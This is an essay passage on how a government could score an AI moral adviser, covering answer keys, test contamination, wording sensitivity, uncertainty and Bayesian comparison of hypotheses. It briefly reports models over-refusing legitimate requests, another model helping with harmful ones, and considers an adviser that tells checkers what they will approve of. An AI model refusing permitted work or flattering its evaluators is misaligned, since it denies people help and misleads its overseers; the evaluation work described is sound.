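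Agreement misleads when everyone makes the same mistake. McGrath describes how such a mistake can sustain itself. If a practice is wrong but few people realise it, many decent people will take part, and others will reasonably wonder whether so many of them could be doing something wrong. Agreement is better evidence when it includes those who lose by the verdict, as when landlords accept that they shouldn't keep deposits out of spite. Slaveholders' agreement about slavery left out the people they enslaved, who disagreed.

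We can check some moral claims by looking up a fact. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of John, who already believes that he should give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar and asks a friend who works in the field which one that is. He can check her answer against the charities' results. This tests her knowledge of charities, not her values. A wrong answer is more informative than a right one, because an adviser needs the facts to give good moral advice but can have them and still give bad advice. Cholbi says that someone who didn't know which treatments prolong life could not be an expert on the ethics of dying.

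An official can also check whether the adviser treats like cases alike. The same paper describes a teacher who worries about grading an essay too harshly because the student has disrupted his class all term. The official could ask the adviser to grade this essay twice, once with a note about the student's behaviour and once without. If the grades differ, she knows that at least one is wrong, even if she doesn't know what the grade should be.

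With enough pairs of this kind, she can set an upper limit on the adviser's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose the 200 questions were 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions, and both questions in each pair had the same right answer. If the adviser contradicted itself on 12 pairs, it got exactly one question wrong in each. It therefore got at most 188 questions right, so a marker who gave it 190 must have made a mistake.

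A perfectly consistent adviser can still be wrong about everything, as a consistent bigot would be. A consistency test also requires deciding which cases are alike. People generally agree that a student's behaviour in class shouldn't affect an essay's grade, but they disagree about whether the difference between a chicken and a mealworm matters, and the test can't settle that disagreement.

Outcomes provide a fourth kind of check, for whole societies as well as individuals. McGrath suggests that unrest is evidence of injustice. If riots regularly followed the policies an adviser recommended, that would count against the adviser. But the absence of riots is weak evidence in its favour. The philosopher Peter Railton, drawing on historical research, noted that groups who have suffered for a long time often act only when someone threatens an entitlement they are used to. A society can therefore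 treat people badly for generations, and animals badly forever, without much unrest.

A fifth possibility is that the adviser gives an argument that the official could not have found herself but can follow once she sees it. She can then discover that the adviser is a better judge than she is, which she could never do if she counted every disagreement as its mistake. In one of Nguyen's examples, an academic supervisor keeps challenging a student's views. The student usually ends up thinking that his arguments are better than her original ones, so she has reason to regard him as the better judge. Similarly, McGrath writes that if I have often come to agree with you after we disagreed, it may be reasonable for me to think that you are right about the issues we still disagree about.

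The officials could apply this to the 10 answers they marked wrong. If they hear the adviser's reasons and change their minds about six, its score rises to 196, and they have learned that it was right on six questions where they had been wrong. But reviewing only these 10 can never lower the score, so they should also hear the best objections to a sample of the 190 answers they marked right.

The officials may come to agree with the adviser just because it is persuasive. McGrath's test counts changes of mind that follow "further reflection, experience, or discussion", and these are not equally good evidence that the adviser was right. An official who reads its case for stricter rules on care homes and is convinced the same day may have responded to its prose. Her agreement is much better evidence if it follows a month of working in a care home, or conversations with residents' relatives who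 have never heard of the adviser.

Finally, later generations sometimes come to accept a view that was unpopular when someone first defended it. Jeremy Bentham argued early on that animals' suffering matters, and John Stuart Mill was an early defender of women's rights. Both were utilitarians, and Pierson and Gibert ask McGrath whether this record is evidence for what utilitarians say today, for instance about the importance of future people. She replies that it does count in their favour, but that one would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others.

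Such a comparison would have to include the reformers' failures, which people tend to forget. It would also treat today's opinions as the correct answers, and opinion can shift for reasons that have little to do with argument. McGrath thinks that American attitudes to same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s largely because well-liked public figures came out as gay. She regards that change as progress, but a society could come to accept something bad in the same way.

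A more basic problem is that when a language model condemns slavery, it is repeating what nearly everyone wrote in the century and a half before its training. It would deserve credit for foresight only if its training data ended by, say, 1750. The officials could record the model's unpopular opinions now and judge them in 50 years, but they have to decide about insect farms sooner.

### What the officials can check about insects

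The adviser answered that the insects' suffering justifies a ban. The officials can break this into smaller claims and look for a way to check each one.

| Claim | Kind of check | Can the officials check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing suffering without a good reason is wrong | Near-universal agreement | Yes |
| Farmed flies can suffer | Facts | Partly, because biologists still disagree |
| A ban would reduce animal suffering overall, allowing for what farmers would use as feed instead | Facts | Partly, by estimating the effects |
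| If the law should take account of crabs' suffering, it should take account of flies' too | Consistency | Yes, if they find no relevant difference between the two |
| The possible suffering of trillions of insects outweighs cheaper feed and farmers' livelihoods | None | No |

Consistency may give the officials a stronger argument than they expect. Flies have met more of the criteria for sentience than crabs had when British law recognised crabs as sentient, so anyone who wants to include crabs and leave out flies has to justify the difference, even if the evidence is patchy. But consistency doesn't justify a ban, because Britain still allows people to catch, cook and eat crabs. It would support taking flies into account and perhaps regulating how farmers kill them.

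None of the six checks can settle the last claim in the table. People don't agree about it. Knowing more biology would not settle how much weight the officials should give a one-in-ten chance of very faint suffering when they multiply it by a trillion. Comparing the flies with a similar case, shrimps, doesn't help, because people disagree about shrimps for the same reasons. The officials can't use feedback, because flies can't report that their lives have improved and a ban would mean that most of the flies never existed. The arguments on each side depend on a premise about how to add up tiny chances of tiny harms, and people who understand the premise still disagree about whether to accept it. We also don't yet know what later generations will think of the claim.

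Cholbi's comparison with science helps explain why this happens. Physicists can disagree about theory and still be experts, because everyone can agree on whether observations match their theories' predictions. In ethics, people's judgements about particular cases take the place of observations. But people usually turn to a moral expert when those judgements are themselves in dispute, and they are partly asking what they "ought to 'observe'". When the officials ask about insects, they are asking the adviser for the same judgements they would need to check its answer.

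### Who is checking, and when

The table's entries apply to these officials at this time, and some would differ for other people. Sliwa compares applying a moral concept to reading an X-ray. A trainee sees white blotches, while a doctor who has learned from looking at many X-rays can tell a disease from a flaw in the picture. Sliwa suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may similarly be quicker to notice unfairness than an only child, and that a student from a minority group may be better than her white classmates at telling whether a joke is racist or merely tasteless. She adds that background doesn't guarantee such skill. But if the test includes a question about a racist joke, it would be sensible to ask which officials are in a position to mark it.

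A government also needs to consider whether its opponents would mark the answers the same way. It could give the 200 questions to a group of insect farmers and a group of animal welfare campaigners, have each group write its own answer key, and keep only the questions on which the two keys agree. Both sides would then have to accept the score. But the test would probably lose most of its questions about animals, which are the ones most like the question about the ban.

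People can also become able to check a moral claim over time. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, points out that people facing a serious moral decision rarely trust their first reaction. They collect information, think of similar cases, ask whether self-interest is influencing them and talk to people they respect. They expect their future selves to be better judges, or they wouldn't go to the trouble. An official who can't say in March whether it is wrong to pay a kidney donor may be able to say so in September, and she can then use that question to test an adviser. She has to prepare without that adviser's help, because otherwise she may have absorbed its answer.

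Preparation can also make people less confident. Lohmar notes that people who think hard about a moral question sometimes find it much less clear than they first believed. Officials who spent a summer on their 200 questions might well find that they could no longer mark a few they had earlier marked with confidence.

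## Building and scoring a moral track record for an AI

The officials now have some moral questions they can check, and they want to use them to score an adviser. They have to choose the questions, decide what counts as a good answer, keep the questions out of the adviser's training data, vary the wording, grade the adviser's reasons and work out how uncertain the score is. A mistake at any of these steps can give an adviser an undeserved score of 190.

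In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, published a plan for such tests in *Nature*. Their central distinction is between moral *performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral *competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university. A model might perform well without competence by reproducing what people usually say about similar cases, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. This matters even if the officials only care whether an answer is right, because an imitator needs good answers to imitate, and on insect farming there may be none. Joshua May doubts that current AI systems have moral competence and says that nobody yet has tests that could establish it.

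*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts on cases. Only 41 per cent checked whether the verdicts were consistent, 39 per cent assessed the quality of the reasoning, and 4 per cent tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information.

### Choosing the questions

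A model can get a high score on a moral test because the questions are easy. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements of real dilemmas with people's, and found that they matched well where people agreed but poorly where people were divided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models usually sided with the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or drinking habits, but when the patients differed in several ways at once, the models often weighed those differences differently from people.

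A test made of checkable questions will lean towards easy ones, since wide agreement is one of the main ways to check an answer. The officials can reduce this problem by asking a panel of citizens the same questions and reporting the adviser's score by level of agreement. The adviser might correctly answer all 120 questions on which the panel was nearly unanimous, and 70 of the 80 on which a quarter of the panel dissented. Its total would still be 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent, but its score on the harder questions would be 87.5 per cent.

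The right answers also need to vary. If the right answer to 180 of the 200 questions is "that would be wrong", an adviser that condemns everything will score 90 per cent. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar 2026), a review of experiments by the author's own lab, describes a test that guarded against this. It mixed users' requests for help in getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules with harmful requests that a model would be right to refuse. GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok was willing to help with the first kind, but also with many of the harmful requests. Either could have looked excellent on a test that contained only one kind of request. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the two kinds apart.

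Most test cases are also much tidier than real ones. Over half the papers in *Beyond Verdicts* used artificial dilemmas, such as runaway trolleys, and only a fifth used cases from real life. Snoswell and colleagues complain that reducing a situation to its morally relevant facts is already 99 per cent of the work. A minister is more likely to give the adviser a 300-page file on the insect industry that doesn't highlight the paragraph about how the insects die.

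*Discerning What Matters* tested how much this helps. On standard cases, GPT-4o did better than people without expertise in ethics on four of five aspects of moral reasoning. The researchers then wrote new cases with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary by Lazar's MINT Lab.

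That experiment used only a dozen cases and models that are now old. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a larger test that the lab built later. The researchers generated over 4,000 short cases, kept 1,000, and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat, and asked again. The models' lists hardly changed. Lazar thinks models may have more or less mastered this skill for short texts, though he allows that the test may not be demanding enough. Because the test compares a model's second list with its first, a model that overlooked the insects' suffering both times would get full marks.

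### Settling what counts as a good answer

One way to grade advice is to ask people how good it seems. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, The Decoder reports. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but not significantly different in nuance.

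This measures *perceived* expertise, as the title indicates. The raters could not know which advice was right, and they may have responded to how it was written. An earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that the difference in ratings came from style.

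Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its own writing. They also recruited a panel of academics and clergy, who knew more about ethics than laypeople. Without knowing which advice was the AI's, laypeople chose it 59.6 per cent of the time and the experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time. The expert group was too small to show a real preference for the AI, but there was no sign that experts saw flaws that laypeople missed. A preference between two pieces of advice can't show that either is correct. Preference would be a particularly poor standard for the officials, because developers already train models to give answers that raters like.

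Another standard is agreement with what most people think, but the score depends on the statistic used. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two older models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the real ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations. This can happen because correlation ignores exaggeration. If people rate three acts at −2, +1 and +2, and a model predicts −4, +2 and +4, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every prediction is wrong. The officials avoid this problem by counting right and wrong verdicts.

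They still need an answer key, and Snoswell and colleagues think that tests of moral competence should mostly do without one. Three-quarters of the papers they surveyed compared models' verdicts with some set of reference answers. But on most complicated moral questions reasonable people disagree, and taking a vote doesn't reliably produce a sensible key. Different ways of combining people's judgements give different results, and the combined judgements can contradict one another. Three citizens might hold these views:

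| | Can farmed insects suffer? | If they can, should we ban the farms? | Should we ban the farms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second citizen | Yes | No | No |
| Third citizen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent, even though each citizen's view is consistent. An official who used the bottom row as her answer key would mark an adviser wrong for drawing the obvious conclusion from two answers she had marked right.

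Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is *reasonable*. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar situations alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. They take the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought people with different moral views could still cooperate if they were reasonable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also avoids a human answer key, and proposes measuring competence by structural conditions before anyone decides which values a model should have.

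This is a sensible way to test an adviser that has to serve people with many different outlooks, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to defer. Reasonable people can support or oppose a ban on insect farming, so an adviser with a perfect record of reasonableness could recommend either. Its record would give the government good reason to believe the recommendation wasn't outrageous, but no reason to choose a ban over no ban. Lazar raises a related worry about superintelligence. A thoroughgoing libertarian who builds morality around selfish non-interference might count as reasonable, and Lazar is not sure that reasonableness is a high enough standard for such a system.

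The case against answer keys is also weaker for the officials' test than for most tests, because Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases and the officials have deliberately picked questions they can check. The officials could mark the answers to those questions as right or wrong, and mark the adviser's reasoning on a separate set of disputed questions. Adding the two marks would be a mistake, because good arguments on disputed questions could then make up for wrong answers on easy ones.

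### Keeping the questions out of the training data

A model may have seen a test question and its answer during training, a problem researchers call contamination. Of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts*, 66 used a fixed set of cases, and newer models may well have trained on the widely available sets. Dillion and colleagues' test may also have been contaminated, since Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended. Meincke and colleagues used only dilemmas published after the release of the model they were testing. The AI's advice still did well, so memorised columns can't fully explain its good results.

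The officials should write new questions and keep them private. This is hard if they can't run the model on their own machines, because the questions then pass through the developer's computers whenever they use them. In that case, they need the developer to promise not to keep the questions or train on them, and they should replace some of the questions before each new test.

Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing the adviser's scores on new questions with its scores on published ones of similar difficulty. Say it gets 98 out of 100 published questions right and 92 out of 100 new ones. The six-point gap could be a sign of contamination, but chance alone would produce one at least that big about one time in 20. With 400 questions of each kind, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same gap.

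Secrecy solves only part of the problem, because an adviser that can't have memorised the answer to a new question could easily answer it by imitation. A newly written question about a landlord who keeps a deposit out of spite is much like thousands of others that people have discussed online. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend questions designed to mislead a model that guesses what people want to hear. One of their examples is a case of artificial insemination with a very unusual family tree, which resembles few familiar cases.

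### Changing the wording

An adviser that understands a question should give the same answer when someone phrases it differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite each post in up to 11 ways, and asked four other models, all since superseded, who was at fault.

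Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is little more than noise, because the models gave different verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they judged the same post several times. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's usual phrases, altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Adding a line meant to sway the model, such as a claim that friends took the narrator's side, altered 10.8 per cent.

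One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

As with pairs of like cases, every changed verdict means at least one wrong answer, so a model that changed 24.3 per cent of its verdicts could be right at most about 88 per cent of the time across the two versions. Verdicts on the officials' questions should be more stable, because the changes were concentrated in unclear cases. Verdicts that blamed the other party changed 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for verdicts that blamed nobody.

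The format of the question mattered too. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on the original posts. When the researchers submitted posts without instructions to give a verdict, the share of answers that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent. Format can also make a model look worse than it is. RIET Lab tested twelve leading models on a small benchmark of moral reasoning and traced much of the low scoring to the output format and its own framing of the task. The officials should test the adviser in the format that ministers will use, because a score from multiple-choice questions may not apply if ministers type loose questions into a chat window.

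A model could pass all these tests by never changing its verdict, so Haas and colleagues also want testers to change details that matter. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. A model should change its verdict for the party, but not because the lie was told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Getting both cases right is some of the best evidence that a model is not just imitating, because one that has only learned that people condemn lying to a spouse will also condemn the lie about the party.

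### Grading the reasons

An adviser can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so the officials should ask it to explain its reasoning. However, its explanation might be plausible but unrelated to how it reached the verdict. None of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* investigated whether models' stated reasons were the real basis for their verdicts.

Changing a detail of the case can also help test the adviser's explanation. If the adviser says that a landlord must return a deposit because the tenant left the flat clean, an official can ask about a tenant who wrecked the flat. If the verdict stays the same, cleanliness did not decide it. If the verdict changes, the explanation has passed one test, though the adviser might still have left out other influences.

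The quality of the reasons is harder to score. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had experts write 23,018 scoring criteria for 1,000 cases. The best models scored between 60 and 70 per cent overall. According to MINT Lab, models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning. This gap looks like evidence that models have learned to sound harmless without learning to reason.

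*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), by Menghang Zhu and Lazar, disputes this. Nobody had measured how people would score, so it was unclear whether 65 per cent was bad. The experts had also done a different task from the models, writing marking schemes rather than analyses. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking schemes, they scored as high as 89 per cent against the experts' versions. The models' schemes also contained fewer ambiguous criteria. When the researchers removed ambiguities from the experts' schemes, the models' original analyses scored significantly better.

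Lazar concludes that the problem of reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". The experiment does show that *MoReBench* underestimated the models. But listing what a good analysis should cover is easier in one respect than producing one, because the writer doesn't have to weigh the considerations and reach a decision. The weighing is what the government finds hard about insects. A marking scheme can also build in its writer's view on the question under test. If the writer thinks insects' suffering doesn't matter, an answer that ignores it will lose no marks.

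The officials also have to decide who marks the answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* notes that using one language model to judge another's moral competence assumes that the judge already has it. Human markers are often swayed by an answer's length and style, according to Lazar, and may not agree with one another. When two people sorted models' free-form advice into van Nuenen and Sachdeva's five verdicts, they agreed on only 66 per cent of answers, compared with 89 per cent when they only had to say whether the advice blamed the narrator. At least two officials should mark each answer independently and report how often they agree. If they agree only two-thirds of the time, a score of 95 per cent is weak evidence about the adviser.

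Marking answers one at a time doesn't show whether they are consistent with each other. Lazar's lab tested this by writing 100 "ladders", each with seven statements in which something good or bad increased step by step. Models chose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times over. If a model prefers saving ten people to some other outcome, it should prefer saving 100 to that outcome at least as often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, while a model that had not yet had its final stages of training scored 10 per cent. When asked directly, the models put the statements on a ladder in the right order about 97 per cent of the time, so most of the incoherence came from comparing different kinds of thing, which a judgement about insects and feed prices also requires.

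### Reporting the uncertainty

The officials should let the adviser say that it doesn't know. An adviser that gets 190 questions right and declines the other ten is safer than one that gets those ten wrong. Some models need encouragement to decline. In the kidney experiment, models rarely chose to toss a coin when they could, although people often did. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four models choices between two serious values, such as workers' safety and preventing pollution. The models rated these choices as difficult but made them more decisively than people do.

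The score itself is uncertain because the officials could have asked 200 other questions. Let *p* be the share of all questions of this kind that the adviser would get right. The usual way to find a plausible range for *p* is to keep every value that would make a score of 95 per cent unsurprising, which means within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.95 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 200)

The values that satisfy this run from about 91 to 97 per cent. This range is called a 95 per cent confidence interval because ranges calculated this way contain the true figure about 95 per cent of the time.

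The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so that getting one right says nothing about getting the next one right. Real test questions come in families. Suppose the 200 consist of 20 groups of 10, with one group about deposits, one about promises and so on. An adviser that gets one deposit question right will probably get the others right too, so the tenth adds much less information than the first. If the correlation between answers in the same group is *r*, then 200 questions in groups of 10 are worth

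200 / (1 + 9*r*)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 200 / 5.5, or about 36. Replacing 200 with 36 in the first formula widens the interval to between 83 and 99 per cent.

| Correlation within groups | Equivalent number of independent questions | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 91% to 97% |
| 0.5 | about 36 | 83% to 99% |
| 1 | 20 | 76% to 99% |

At the bottom of the middle interval, the adviser would be wrong on 17 per cent of questions, more than three times as often as its score suggests.

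Adding more questions on the same subjects hardly helps. If the officials wrote 100 questions for each of the 20 groups, the 2,000 questions would be worth only about 40 independent ones, assuming the same correlation. Spreading the original 200 over 40 subjects, with five questions on each, would make them worth about 67. Rewording questions has the same limitation. Five versions of each of the original 200 would produce 1,000 answers, which are useful for measuring stability, but it would be wrong to calculate the interval as if there were 1,000 questions.

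None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the answer key, which could make the adviser's true accuracy higher or lower than its score. They also don't reflect which subjects the ten wrong answers fall in, so the officials should check. Ten mistakes spread over ten subjects suggest that the adviser slips occasionally. If all ten are in one subject, the adviser got every question right on 19 subjects and every question wrong on the twentieth, and the government would want to know whether that subject was animals.

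## Working out what the record shows about unchecked questions

Suppose the officials' 200 questions were new, private and varied, their answer key was sound, and the adviser got 190 right. They now know roughly how reliable the adviser is on moral questions they can check. They can't check the insect question, so they still need a reason to think this reliability extends to it.

### A sample of the wrong questions

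A sample supports conclusions about the cases it represents. If the officials could list every moral question a government might face, pick 200 at random and mark the answers, they could use the score to estimate how the adviser does on the whole list. But they can mark answers only to checkable questions, so they have to pick from those.

Suppose the list has 1,000 questions, 900 of them checkable, and the adviser gets 855 of those 900 (95 per cent) right. It could get all of the other 100 right or none of them, so its accuracy on the whole list could be anywhere from 85.5 to 95.5 per cent. If the officials marked all 900 answers instead of a sample of 200, they would be certain about the 855, but they would still have no marked answers from the other 100.

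A large sample can give worse estimates than a much smaller one if its cases are poorly chosen. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from 2021. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents, who were not a random sample of Indian adults, and its estimates were off by 37 per cent on average. The smaller survey had about 2,700 respondents and a more carefully designed sample, and its estimates were off by 14 per cent. The officials' interval of 91 to 97 per cent could mislead them in the same way, because it accounts for chance in which checkable questions were chosen but not for how those questions differ from the ones that can't be checked.

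That difference probably makes the adviser look more reliable on unchecked questions than it is. Checkable questions tend to be easier and less disputed, because the officials, who were not moral experts, had to be able to settle them. The training data also covers them better. It includes thousands of discussions of broken promises, nearly all with the same verdict, but much less about mealworms, and what it does include conflicts. The people who rated the model's answers were also most dependable on questions that laypeople can check.

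The officials could try to correct for this by checking how the score changes as questions become more disputed. In the earlier example, the adviser got every question right when a citizens' panel was nearly unanimous, and 87.5 per cent right when a quarter of the panel dissented. A straight line through those two points reaches 75 per cent where the panel is evenly split. But if the adviser has been following the majority, its score could drop to 50 per cent there, because it would have no majority to follow. To choose between these forecasts, the officials need to know why the adviser has been getting its answers right.

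### Three explanations of the same score

Here are three possible explanations, with invented but not absurd numbers. Under each, the adviser would be expected to get 95 per cent of checkable questions right.

- **Competence.** The adviser has a general ability to work out what matters morally and how much. It gets 90 per cent of uncheckable questions right.
- **Educated opinion.** The adviser reproduces what educated people mostly think. They are usually right about checkable questions, but on uncheckable ones they are divided or haven't thought much, and copying them does no better than tossing a coin.
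- **Approval.** The adviser says what the people checking it will approve of. If they can recognise the right answer, they approve of that. If they can't, they approve of whatever suits them, and the adviser is right only 30 per cent of the time.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such hypotheses in the light of evidence. Start with a *prior* for each hypothesis, which is how probable it seems before the evidence comes in. Multiply the prior by the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. Then divide each result by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*:

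P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E*)

For example, suppose an adviser is equally likely to be infallible or to be guessing on yes-or-no questions, and it gets one question right. The probability that it is infallible and answers correctly is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the probability that it is guessing and answers correctly is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total probability of a correct answer is 0.75, so the probability that the adviser is infallible rises from one half to 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds.

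Now let the officials start with priors of 0.2 for competence, 0.5 for educated opinion and 0.3 for approval. All three hypotheses predict a 95 per cent success rate, so all three give the same probability, *L*, to a score of 190 out of 200. The new probability of competence is

0.2*L* / (0.2*L* + 0.5*L* + 0.3*L*) = 0.2

This is exactly where it started, and the same goes for the other two.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability after 190 out of 200 | Right on uncheckable questions | Product of the last two |
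|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Educated opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Approval | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.52 |

The officials should therefore expect the adviser to be right on 52 per cent of uncheckable questions. If they thought a ban on insect farming was as likely to be right as wrong, and the adviser recommended it, their confidence that the ban is right should rise from 50 per cent to 52.

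The record does establish something, because it all but rules out guessing. An adviser that guesses has a 50 per cent chance on each yes-or-no question, so the odds in favour of any of the three hypotheses over guessing are

(0.95¹⁹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰) / 0.5²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ to 1

Even if the questions overlap so much that they are worth only 36 independent ones, the odds are still more than 50 million to 1. But ruling out guessing gives the officials little more reason to trust the adviser's answer about the insects. Suppose they had begun 90 per cent sure that the adviser was guessing, and had split the other 10 per cent among the three hypotheses in the same proportions as before. They would have expected it to get 50.2 per cent of uncheckable questions right before seeing the record, and 52 per cent after.

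### How much depends on the priors

Since the record doesn't change the balance between the three hypotheses, the answer depends on the balance the officials started with.

| Prior for competence | Prior for educated opinion | Prior for approval | Expected score on uncheckable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 44% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 52% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 57% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 72% |
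| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 86% |

A minister who is already 90 per cent confident of the adviser's competence can reasonably give its answer a lot of weight, while a colleague who gives competence one chance in 20 should give it almost none. Both can accept the record in full and still disagree. More questions of the same kind won't reduce their disagreement, because a score of 1,900 out of 2,000 would also leave every row of the table unchanged. The officials would need a prior for competence of about 0.79 to expect a score of 80 per cent on uncheckable questions, if educated opinion and approval kept their original proportions.

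The result also depends on the three hypotheses predicting exactly the same score. If competence predicted 96 per cent and the other two predicted 92, a score of 190 would favour competence by about 3 to 1, and the expected score on uncheckable questions would rise from 52 to about 64 per cent. But nobody can predict a morally competent AI's score to within four percentage points. The officials would do better to find questions on which the hypotheses predict very different scores.

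### Testing an adviser on past moral errors

Educated people have often been wrong about moral questions and later changed their minds. On such questions, an adviser with moral competence should often be right, while one that copied the opinion of the time, or had learned to please people who held it, should usually be wrong.

The researcher Carl Shulman makes a broader proposal of this kind in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He suggests finding rules of good reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then extending them to harder subjects such as philosophy. As a demanding test along the way, he asks whether an AI using those rules could have predicted quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900.

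Suppose the officials find 20 moral questions on which educated opinion was wrong and later corrected. Competence predicts that the adviser will get 80 per cent of them right, and the other two hypotheses predict 20 per cent. Each right answer is then four times as likely under competence (0.8 / 0.2), and each wrong answer is four times as likely under its rivals. If the adviser gets 16 right and 4 wrong, four of the right answers cancel out the wrong ones, and the remaining 12 favour competence by

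4¹² = 16,777,216 to 1

With the original priors, the odds on competence started at 4 to 1 against, so they end at about 4 million to 1 in favour. The expected score on uncheckable questions rises from 52 per cent to almost 90. The officials would learn far more about the insect question from these 20 questions than they did from the first 200.

The figure of 17 million assumes that the 20 errors were separate mistakes. Shulman points out that big historical questions are correlated, so an AI that has learned the answer about quantum mechanics has partly learned the answer about nuclear weapons. Similarly, barring women from universities, medicine and voting may all have been one mistake about women. If the 20 questions count as only five independent ones, the ratio falls to 4³, or 64 to 1, which still makes competence about 94 per cent probable.

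The adviser could also get all 20 questions right by always rejecting the opinion of the time, so the officials should include questions on which that opinion was right and its critics were wrong.

Making sure that the test is about values is harder. Shulman observes that defenders of old injustices also relied on false factual claims and bad logic. Some argued that women should be barred from a profession because they didn't want to enter it, in which case there was no need to bar them. An adviser that noticed the contradiction would get the question right without any special insight into what women are owed. Spotting such errors would help with the factual side of the insect question, but not with the moral weighing.

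The test fails completely if the adviser has read the corrected view, as a model trained on today's internet almost certainly has. It will give the right answer whichever hypothesis is true, so the ratio falls from 17 million to 1.

Partial exposure does a lot of damage too. Suppose each question has an even chance of being one where the adviser has read the correction, and the officials can't tell which ones those are. The rivals now predict 80 per cent on half the questions and 20 per cent on the other half, which averages 50 per cent. A score of 16 out of 20 then favours competence by

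(0.8 / 0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.5)⁴ ≈ 47 to 1

### Models that have read only old text

One remedy is to test a model whose training data could not have included the correction. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 isn't enough, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Further training a modern model on old books has a similar weakness. *ProgressGym* (2024) describes models meant to represent people of each century from the 13th to the 21st, but the researchers made them by further training Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text.

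A cleaner method is to train a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained this way on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 54 billion tokens with an earlier cutoff date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the method to Classical Chinese. Including a model from another culture could make a test less dependent on the mistakes of one culture. For instance, researchers could ask a Chinese model about foot-binding, which was still common in 1840.

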